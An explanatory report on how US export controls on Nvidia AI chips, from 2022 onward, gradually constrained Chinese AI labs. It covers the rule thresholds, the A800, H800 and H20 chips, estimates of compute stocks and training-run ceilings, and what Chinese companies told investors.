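# The delayed effect of US AI chip controls on Chinese frontier AI labs, 2022–2025

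## What the rules restricted, and what chips do in training and inference

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI computing. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba kept training strong models over the same years, so either the rules did little or their effect took years to arrive. Determining which is true requires knowing which chips a Chinese lab could still buy at each date and what it could do with them.

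### What training and inference ask of a chip

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to process text in small pieces called tokens. Training sets the parameters. The computer predicts the next token of a text, measures its error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the final run produces the released model. Inference means running a finished model, either to answer users or to generate data for further training.

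Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs) because they carry out thousands of these multiplications in parallel. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token.

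Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 475 years, 2,000 would need about 87 days, and 10,000 would need about 17 days. Arithmetic speed therefore determines how long a run takes on a given number of chips, and a lab with fewer or slower chips can, up to a point, compensate by training for longer.

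The calculation assumes that thousands of chips can work as one machine, which depends on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Groups of chips typically process different batches of text, each with its own copy of the model, and the copies must combine their corrections before the next step. A model too big for one chip must also be spread over several, which swap partial results at every layer. Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data, so slow links lower the 40% in the example, though careful programming can avoid some of this waiting by moving data while the chips calculate.

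Memory is the remaining constraint. A processor can only multiply numbers that have reached it, and data-centre chips keep those numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. The chip is limited by both the size of this memory and its bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double, so memory has become scarcer relative to arithmetic speed.

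Memory bandwidth matters most in inference. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. The H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could process about 7,000 tokens a second, since each token takes only two FLOP per parameter, so they sit idle most of the time. Serving many users at once helps, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every user. But each conversation also takes up memory, so memory capacity limits how many the chip can handle at once.

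Reinforcement learning, which labs use to teach models to reason through mathematics and code, combines training and inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing because an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. Only updating the parameters resembles ordinary training. A chip with plenty of memory but slow arithmetic can therefore help make a model, even if it would be a poor choice for pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from raw text.

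### October 2022: fast and well connected

The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China some weeks before the first rule appeared. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the A100 and the forthcoming H100 needed a licence for China with immediate effect, according to the company filing reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). It then made narrow exceptions for the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100, and for support to American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, according to a later filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

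The October rule replaced this instruction to one company with a general test. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect for chips on 21 October 2022. It caught a chip only if the chip met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more, counting both directions together and leaving out traffic with its own memory.
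- Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.

In later rules, BIS calls the second quantity total processing performance (TPP). In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding any gain from shortcuts some chips take when many of the numbers are zero.

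The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB a second. Both thresholds are at or just under these figures. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by staying below either one, and Nvidia chose to slow the links. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the resulting A800 and H800 as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Language-model training hardly needs 64-bit arithmetic, though scientific simulation does. Nvidia could not have complied by slowing the links with a setting that buyers might undo, because the rule also covers chips that "are programmable to have" the higher transfer rate.

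The licence requirement for chips above the threshold came close to a ban, because BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, software or tools, including the Nvidia processors made in Taiwan.

At this stage, BIS described the rules' purpose broadly. It said they were meant to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for uses contrary to US security interests, including weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

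### October 2023: density instead of interconnect

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the test was too narrow. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports that chips outside the 2022 definition could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a description that fits the A800 and H800 exactly. The purpose had also become more specific. One heading describes changes to the thresholds "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips).

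The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect condition, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of the speed of its links. Manufacturers could have avoided this threshold by selling the same computing power as several less powerful chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. For example, three chips that each had a TPP of 1,600 and 200 square millimetres of silicon would together match the 4,800 threshold, but each would need a licence because its density is 8.

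Below this, BIS set a lower tier for chips that a well-funded buyer might still use to train large systems. It covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters of these chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection instead of applying for a licence. Neither tier covered chips with a TPP under 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

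Together, the thresholds leave little room for a data-centre chip that needs neither a licence nor notice. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need a density below 1.6, which takes over 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, far more than manufacturers can print as a single piece. The practical ceiling is therefore a TPP just under 2,400, on a large chip with low performance for its area. Nvidia's H20 fits that description closely, with a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9. Neither TPP nor density depends on memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100.

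The rule also extended the controls to more countries. Nvidia (2023) told investors on 17 October that the licence requirement covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among others. The requirement applied to sales to China and many other countries, and to buyers elsewhere whose parent company was headquartered in China. BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

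The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that on 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply the controls at once to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Nvidia had been pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the mid-November deadline. When a commenter asked for longer notice periods, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The same reasoning applies to the A800 and H800, which stayed legal until the second rule covered them.

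### December 2024: memory and the tools to make chips

The third rule shifted the controls from finished chips to what China would need to make its own. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance for the memory controls due by 31 December. It requires a licence for HBM with bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre of the memory stack. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit. An exception covers stacks below 3.3 GB a second per square millimetre, but only if American or allied companies handle and account for the memory up to and including packaging, the step that joins it to a processor.

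The rule again limits density, because designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. BIS argues that a faster processor cannot reach its full speed without memory to match, and calls HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". It adds that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the supply would slow their production.

The control applies to HBM sold by itself. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, only the processor thresholds apply. The December rule therefore did not restrict the H20, which has 96 GB of HBM, but it denied the same kind of memory to Chinese firms that wanted to build a competing chip.

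The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), lists the rest of the package. The agency put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also added 140 entities, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, to the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. According to the announcement, the two main objectives are to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and to hinder its development of a chip industry that could do without foreign suppliers.

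### The five chips

The table compares the Nvidia chips most relevant to the history of the controls. The hardware figures are Nvidia's peak specifications for the server versions that large clusters use. For the A100 and A800, the figures are for the 80 GB model. A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of an H100.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | H100e | Memory | Interconnect | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
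|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 GB, read at 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Until 26 August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 80 GB, read at 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | From its launch in late 2022 to 23 October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 1 | 80 GB, read at 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Never |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 1 | 80 GB, read at 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | From its launch in early 2023 to 23 October 2023 |
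| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB, read at 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | From its launch in early 2024 to 9 April 2025 |

Published accounts put the H800's interconnect bandwidth at either 300 or 400 GB a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and its engineers give the figure as 400, compared with 900 for the H100. Their figure is better evidence because they had to design their software around the limit. A transfer that takes one second between two H100s takes 2.25 seconds between two H800s. The two chips are equal in arithmetic and memory, so an H800 is as good as an H100 for work that seldom moves data between chips.

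H100e is convenient for adding up a mixed stock of chips, but it leaves out link speed, memory speed and software. An H800 counts as a full H100 despite its slower links. An H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100, although it reads its memory faster and can generate tokens for a single user at least as quickly. Software matters when a lab moves from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones.

Measured by peak arithmetic performance, the second rule was much stricter. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025 with the fastest chip that each set of thresholds would have allowed into China. Nvidia's chip had 3.54 times the TPP of the fastest chip allowed under the 2022 thresholds, and 23.6 times that of the fastest allowed under the thresholds in force by 2025, whose limits for processors date from October 2023. The comparison assumes that the controls hold and that no company outside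 their reach sells comparable chips.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence for China, as Nvidia (2025) reported with its quarterly results. The government did not publish a new threshold. The requirement also covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter to April 2026. Memory thus became a test for finished chips as well, two and a half years after the first rule.

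The US licensed some H20 sales from August 2025 and, from February 2026, sales of small quantities of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory. By late April 2026, Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that the company had stopped selling AI chips there.

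## How a chip ban comes to limit a training run, and how long that takes

A licence requirement stops a lab from buying more chips, but the lab keeps the ones it already has. A ban therefore starts to limit training only when the lab needs more computing power than those chips can supply. The public sees the effect later still, when the lab releases a model trained on too few chips.

### From the rule to the model

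The first part of the delay is the time between a rule taking effect and chip orders stopping. Orders continued after the October 2022 rule because the A800 and H800 chips remained legal to export. Former officials told Gregory Allen, a think-tank analyst who testified to the US House science committee, that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before the second rule.

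At first, a chip ban mostly raises a lab's costs, because the chips already installed keep running after deliveries end. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that recent generations of AI chips stayed in use for training frontier models for about four years. Older chips use more electricity for the same work and exchange data more slowly, but a lab can write better software or spend more to compensate, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) points out.

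The shortage worsens as training runs grow. A lab for which 2,000 chips were enough to train one model may want 10,000 for the next, and at some point it wants more than it has. Its American competitors buy each new generation of chips, while the performance threshold for chips sold to the Chinese lab has not changed since 2023.

Months pass between a lab installing chips and releasing a model trained on them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips began reaching customers around the start of 2025, but as of that December, IFP knew of no published model trained on them. Labs often don't disclose their hardware, so the true lag may have been shorter. Still, comparisons of published Chinese and American models in 2025 mostly reflected chips bought in 2023 and 2024.

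A rule on rented computing shows how much of the delay comes from the stock of chips, because a company that loses rented access keeps none of the chips it was using. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned the day before the rule took effect that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a smaller lab, expected its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. These are forecasts by companies with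 an interest in the rule, but the industry foresaw the problem in less than two years.

### Estimates of the delay

The most specific estimate comes from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025) argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, policies on chip production will come too late to matter. Erich Grunewald, who researches export controls, replied that controls on chips work faster than controls on the tools that make them. He estimated that a lab needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. He gave the total as one to two years, although his ranges add up to between one and two and a half. Effects on inference could come sooner, because a finished model needs no further development. The post's author accepted his timing.

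Grunewald's ranges imply that the first effect on models would come between October 2023 and April 2025 if the delay is counted from October 2022, and between October 2024 and April 2026 if it is counted from the H800 ban in October 2023. Both windows assume that the lab needed new chips for its next model. A lab with spare chips would not be affected until it needed more than it had, so for such a lab the estimate is closer to a minimum.

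Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to affect AI labs than controls on chips, because they have to limit chip production first. Grunewald gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the sale of one to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2019. In his view, the resulting limit on SMIC was apparent by 2023. He expected tool controls imposed in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models one or two years later, around 2030, while chip controls imposed at the same time could affect models by 2027. He expected the delay for controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software to fall between the two.

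After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Lennart Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that real restriction had begun only in October 2023 and that the controls "haven't yet had time to bite". They argued that the first year of the rules had little effect because the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's work. Chinese companies were still running data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to be tested when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expanding. Heim made the same point the following month in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), written with Ashley Lin, which describes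 export controls as "cumulative constraints" that do not create absolute barriers.

Heim and Huang's timing fits Grunewald's, as the 15 months that had passed since October 2023 were near the early end of his range. The weakness of their argument is its lack of a date, which lets supporters respond to every good Chinese model by saying that the controls need more time. However, Heim and Huang did expect a significant effect on China's frontier models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips for training, and later evidence can check that condition.

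AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) reviewed three years of benchmark results and concluded that chip controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". It allowed that the gap in chips might grow over the next year or two, but saw the opposite trend so far. Part of the disagreement over the controls' effect is about when to start counting. The three years run from October 2022, but only 21 months had passed since the H800 ban. Benchmarks also can't show what Chinese labs would have trained with more chips. They do show that whatever shortage existed by mid-2025 had not pushed Chinese models far behind.

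### Four kinds of shortage

A lab can be short of chips in several ways, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

| Shortage | What happens to the lab | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-size limit | Its final training run is smaller than it wanted | Developers say they planned a larger run and lacked the chips, or the lab's runs stop growing near the most its chips allow |
| Run delay | A shortage, or a forced change of chips, postpones or spoils a training run | A planned date, a missed date and an account from inside the lab that blames chips |
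| Research limit | It runs fewer or smaller experiments | Staff describe cancelled experiments or long queues for chips |
| Serving limit | It can serve fewer users, or only more slowly | Usage caps, suspended sign-ups, slow responses |

Limits on run size, delays to runs and limits on research count here as constraints on training. A limit on serving does not, but it can become a training constraint if a lab moves chips from training to serving.

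Serving limits are the easiest to observe because users run into them. After R1's release, DeepSeek restricted developers' access to its models, presumably because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers. In November 2026 it also cut off long conversations and capped daily use for people who did not pay, according to reports described in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Neither episode shows that DeepSeek trained a smaller model than it wanted.

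Outsiders can tell that a training run is late if they know the original schedule, but chips are rarely the only possible cause. Z.AI, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 and missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources said this was partly because American labs had made distillation harder, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The same person said the new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. So the delay that had already happened was at least partly due to something other than chips, while the delay attributed to chips was still a prediction.

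Limits on research are much harder to see from outside, and they may matter most. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The spending figures for the two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.AI, came from stock-market filings. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the total at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.AI and 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest went on experiments, data generation, unreleased models and other research. A chip shortage could therefore cut deeply into the research a lab uses to decide what to train, even if the lab completed its final run at full size. RAND compares this research to chemistry, where many mixtures fail before the final formula is found.

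A follower may need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.AI's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Differences in budget also complicate the comparison. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.AI spent $216 million over roughly comparable 12-month periods. Labs with budgets that small would run fewer experiments than OpenAI even if they could buy any chip they wanted, so a low research budget is weak evidence that export controls had an effect unless the lab had money it could not spend.

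A small final run may mean that the lab had too few chips, or that it had found a way to train with less compute. Estimating the largest run the lab could have done helps distinguish between the two.

### When training runs outgrow the stock

Suppose a lab can buy no more chips. Let C be the largest run its stock allows, R the size of the run it needs today, and g the factor by which that need grows each year. After t years the lab needs a run of R × gᵗ. Setting this equal to C gives the time until the stock becomes too small:

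t = ln(C/R) / ln(g)

Suppose a lab has 10,000 H800s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and can devote all of them to one run for 90 days at 35% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the largest possible run is 10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the lab currently needs a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek's V3 run, its chips allow one about eight times larger.

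Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year for leading models developed outside China and 2.9-fold for Chinese ones. Counting from V3's release in December 2024, the lab would reach its ceiling in about 1.3 years (spring 2026) at the higher rate and about 2.0 years (the end of 2026) at the lower. Epoch AI's other ways of fitting the same data give rates between 3.1 and 4.4, and so dates in between. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a lab that wants to keep up with American rivals, because the lower one comes from Chinese labs' actual runs, which shortages may already have limited.

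Because the formula uses logarithms, stockpiling buys less time than one might expect. Doubling the number of chips postpones the ceiling by only five months at 4.8-fold growth and eight months at 2.9-fold. The other inputs are uncertain enough to matter more:

| Assumption changed | Largest run (FLOP) | Years to ceiling at 4.8-fold growth | Years to ceiling at 2.9-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
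| None | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Chips reach 15% of peak speed | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Run lasts 180 days | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 70% of chips are serving users | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lab has 50,000 H800s | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The low figure for speed and the 35% in the main example are the bottom and top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on H800s. The share of chips serving users comes from Heim and Huang, who put it at 60–80% of an AI company's computing. They also mention reports that DeepSeek had a cluster of 50,000 H800s. The dates in the table, counted from V3's release, run from mid-2025 to mid-2028, which is too wide a range to show the year in which a particular lab ran out. The stock includes only chips that the lab itself can use, so DeepSeek gained nothing from China's idle chips. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of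 the country's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

The ceiling can also change over time. If it changes by a factor h each year, ln(g/h) replaces ln(g) in the formula. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs were getting longer by about 1.4 times a year. A lab that raises its ceiling by lengthening its runs at that pace reaches it after 1.7 years instead of 1.3, with a run of about 160 days. Runs cannot keep lengthening like this for long, since Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Smuggled or rented chips also raise the ceiling. Chip failures lower it slightly. If one chip in ten broke each year and the lab could not replace it, the lab would reach the ceiling about a month sooner at 4.8-fold annual growth.

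RAND reports that over 12 years, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. A lab that only wants to match a fixed target, such as the original GPT-4, therefore needs less computing every year and never reaches its computing limit. These savings don't help a lab stay level with the leaders, because the leaders use the better algorithms too and have still been enlarging their training runs.

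Most Chinese labs have been somewhere between these cases. A lab content to stay a year behind needs about a fourteenth of the computing that the leaders use now, because the leaders' runs were 4.8 times smaller a year ago and a year of better algorithms cuts the requirement by another factor of 2.8. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a wider range for algorithmic progress, with effective computing doubling every 5 to 14 months, which puts the fraction between a twenty-fifth and a ninth. With the central figures, the lab reaches its ceiling about 1.7 years later than it would if it tried to stay level. A chip shortage could therefore show up as a slightly longer lag behind the American labs, without any run obviously failing.

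The size of the run a lab wants matters more than any of this. The example starts from the run DeepSeek chose to do, which was small by American standards. The largest run Epoch AI had on record when it compiled its figures used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. That is nearly 19 times what 10,000 H800s could do in 90 days. If the largest runs grew 4.8-fold a year, that many H800s became too few for a run of leading size around September 2023, before the United States had restricted the chip. The same stock would have been enough until 2026 for a lab with DeepSeek's more modest plans.

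## The A800 and H800, sold legally until October 2023

Nvidia was selling the A800, a legal substitute for the A100, in China within weeks of the October 2022 rule. On 8 November, 18 days after the rule took effect, Euronews (2022) reported that at least two major Chinese server makers were offering the A800, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100. Nvidia announced the H800, its substitute for the H100, in March 2023.

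### Slower links, the same arithmetic

Nvidia kept the memory and 16-bit arithmetic of the original chips and slowed NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek connected its H800s. Each server holds eight chips, and NVLink gives each chip 200 GB a second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100. Data for other servers leaves through network cards at 50 GB a second per chip, the same speed as in a standard H100 server. A cluster of thousands of H800s can therefore pass data between servers as fast as a cluster of H100s, and only traffic inside each server is slower.

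The cut in NVLink speed matters most when a lab splits each multiplication across several chips that constantly exchange results. DeepSeek's engineers avoided this method in training because NVLink was too slow for it. They also used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) to move data instead of calculating, although a lab with H100s would also have to set some units aside for this.

The slowdown depends on the fraction of time, f, that an H100 cluster would spend waiting for NVLink. Links 2.25 times slower make the run 1 + 1.25f times as long. Taipei Times (2023) reported in May that Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies run models on limited hardware, estimated a slowdown of 10% to 30%. By this formula, his estimate implies that an H100 cluster would spend 8% to 24% of its time waiting. An unnamed industry source in the same article thought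 Alibaba or Baidu could easily afford a worse case, in which training took twice as long and cost $20 million instead of $10 million. For the slower links alone to double the time, an H100 cluster would have to be so poorly engineered that it spent 80% of its time waiting for NVLink.

Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800's links a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together, according to FX Empire. The H800 lost more than the A800, because a faster chip finishes its calculations sooner and then has to wait for data. To stay busy, an A100 needs to do about 520 operations for every byte that passes through its links, and an A800 needs to do 780. The figures for the H100 and H800 are about 1,100 and 2,470. If the limit on links had stayed in place, each new generation of chips would have been harder to keep busy.

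Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, predicted in May 2023 that the gap between the chips sold in China and unrestricted chips would grow quickly, because training requirements were doubling every 6 to 12 months. Rao thought better algorithms could get around the limit for perhaps ten years. The US government dropped the interconnect test that October, before it was clear who was right.

Even the slowed H800 was a large improvement on the chips Chinese companies already had. Tencent estimated that systems with H800s would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, a 2.75-fold speed-up, Taipei Times reported. The H800's peak arithmetic speed is 3.2 times that of the A100 or A800. If Tencent was comparing equal numbers of chips, it expected to get most of that 3.2-fold gain despite the H800's slower links.

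### How many chips Nvidia sold

The best public count comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes its figures for these chips from Epoch AI.

| Chip | When China bought it | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to 2022, before the rule | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
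| Total | | 435,289 | 216,961 |

The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, and the estimate depends on what share went to China. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's quarterly data show how the stock built up. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Quarter | A800s | H800s | H100e, both chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 28,117 (21,489–36,535) | – | 8,865 |
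| Q1 2023 | 29,250 (22,439–38,054) | 7,397 (5,980–9,252) | 16,619 |
| Q2 2023 | 26,235 (20,136–34,327) | 32,275 (26,007–39,805) | 40,547 |
| Q3 2023 | 28,404 (21,885–37,072) | 56,780 (45,740–70,293) | 65,736 |
| Q4 2023 | 9,071 (7,005–11,815) | 19,971 (16,088–24,769) | 22,831 |

Sales of the A800 were steady, and almost all the growth came from the H800. Nvidia sold about 84% of the two chips' combined computing power in April 2023 or later. If the US government had banned both chips at the end of March 2023, a few months after it recognised the problem, China would have received about 25,000 H100e of computing power from them instead of 155,000.

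Nvidia does not publish sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's quarterly AI computing revenue came from each chip and divides that by the chip's price, which it puts at $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800. The result is sensitive to the price used. The estimate of 56,780 H800s for the third quarter of 2023 implies revenue of about $1.7 billion at $30,000 each, but at $35,000 the same revenue would mean about 48,700 chips.

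A wrong price would push every quarter's estimate in the same direction, so the errors would not cancel out. Adding up the quarterly limits gives the widest range, about 93,000 to 158,000 A800s and 94,000 to 144,000 H800s. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI spread the fiscal figures over calendar quarters. The table therefore cannot show whether Nvidia rushed out deliveries in the final weeks of legal sales.

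Epoch AI's count leaves out some less powerful chips. Epoch treats L40 sales as zero and does not count gaming cards, though some developers use these cards for AI. Nvidia listed the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the products that needed a licence under the October 2023 rule.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the 116,423 that Nvidia sold would fill about 57 clusters of that size. Given Rao's slowdown of 10% to 30%, they would match about 90,000 to 106,000 H100s in training. This was not a large stock by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 889,000 H100s in 2023, including 422,000 in the last quarter. But Epoch AI also estimates a typical life of three to six years, so an H800 delivered in mid-2023 would remain useful until between 2026 and 2029.

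### The orders of 2023

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year. They had also bought $4 billion of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024, according to Malay Mail's (2023) account of the report. Epoch AI estimates that A800 sales to all Chinese buyers in 2023 were about 93,000, close enough to suggest that these four companies took most of them. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's price for the A800 draws on the Financial Times.

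Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* attributed the rush partly to concern about tougher American restrictions. But every large internet company also wanted to build a chatbot that year, and a developer of language models told Yicai that chips would stay scarce for one or two years. Companies therefore had reason enough to order early even without the threat of a ban, so it is unclear from the orders how much of the buying was stockpiling.

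Orders for 2024 had passed $5 billion by the autumn, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Fortune described. At about $10,000 for an A800 or $30,000 for an H800, $4–5 billion would have bought between 126,000 and 167,000 H100e, whichever chip the companies chose. The second rule therefore blocked about as much computing power as Nvidia had sold through the two chips in the year they were legal. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand was strong worldwide.

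### What the companies told investors in November 2023

Tencent was the first of the big buyers to report results after the ban. Its president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 15 November that it had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model "for at least a couple more generations", according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). Bloomberg (2023) quoted him as saying that Tencent had been the first to order H800s and had one of the largest inventories in China. He planned to reserve the best chips for training, use the others for inference and look for Chinese suppliers. He thought the ban might affect Tencent's cloud computing business, which rented AI chips to other companies.

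A day later, Alibaba abandoned plans to spin off its cloud division and blamed the new restrictions, Fortune (2023) reported. The company warned that the division might struggle to offer its services and fulfill existing contracts.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, gave the clearest timetable on 21 November. He told analysts in the *BIDU Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that Baidu's reserve of chips would let it keep improving its ERNIE chatbot "for the next year or 2 years". He expected less trouble with inference, which could use weaker chips. Baidu had also cut the cost of running ERNIE by 98% since March, so the same hardware could answer about 50 times as many queries. But Li said the difficulty of getting the best chips would affect the pace of AI development in China in the long run.

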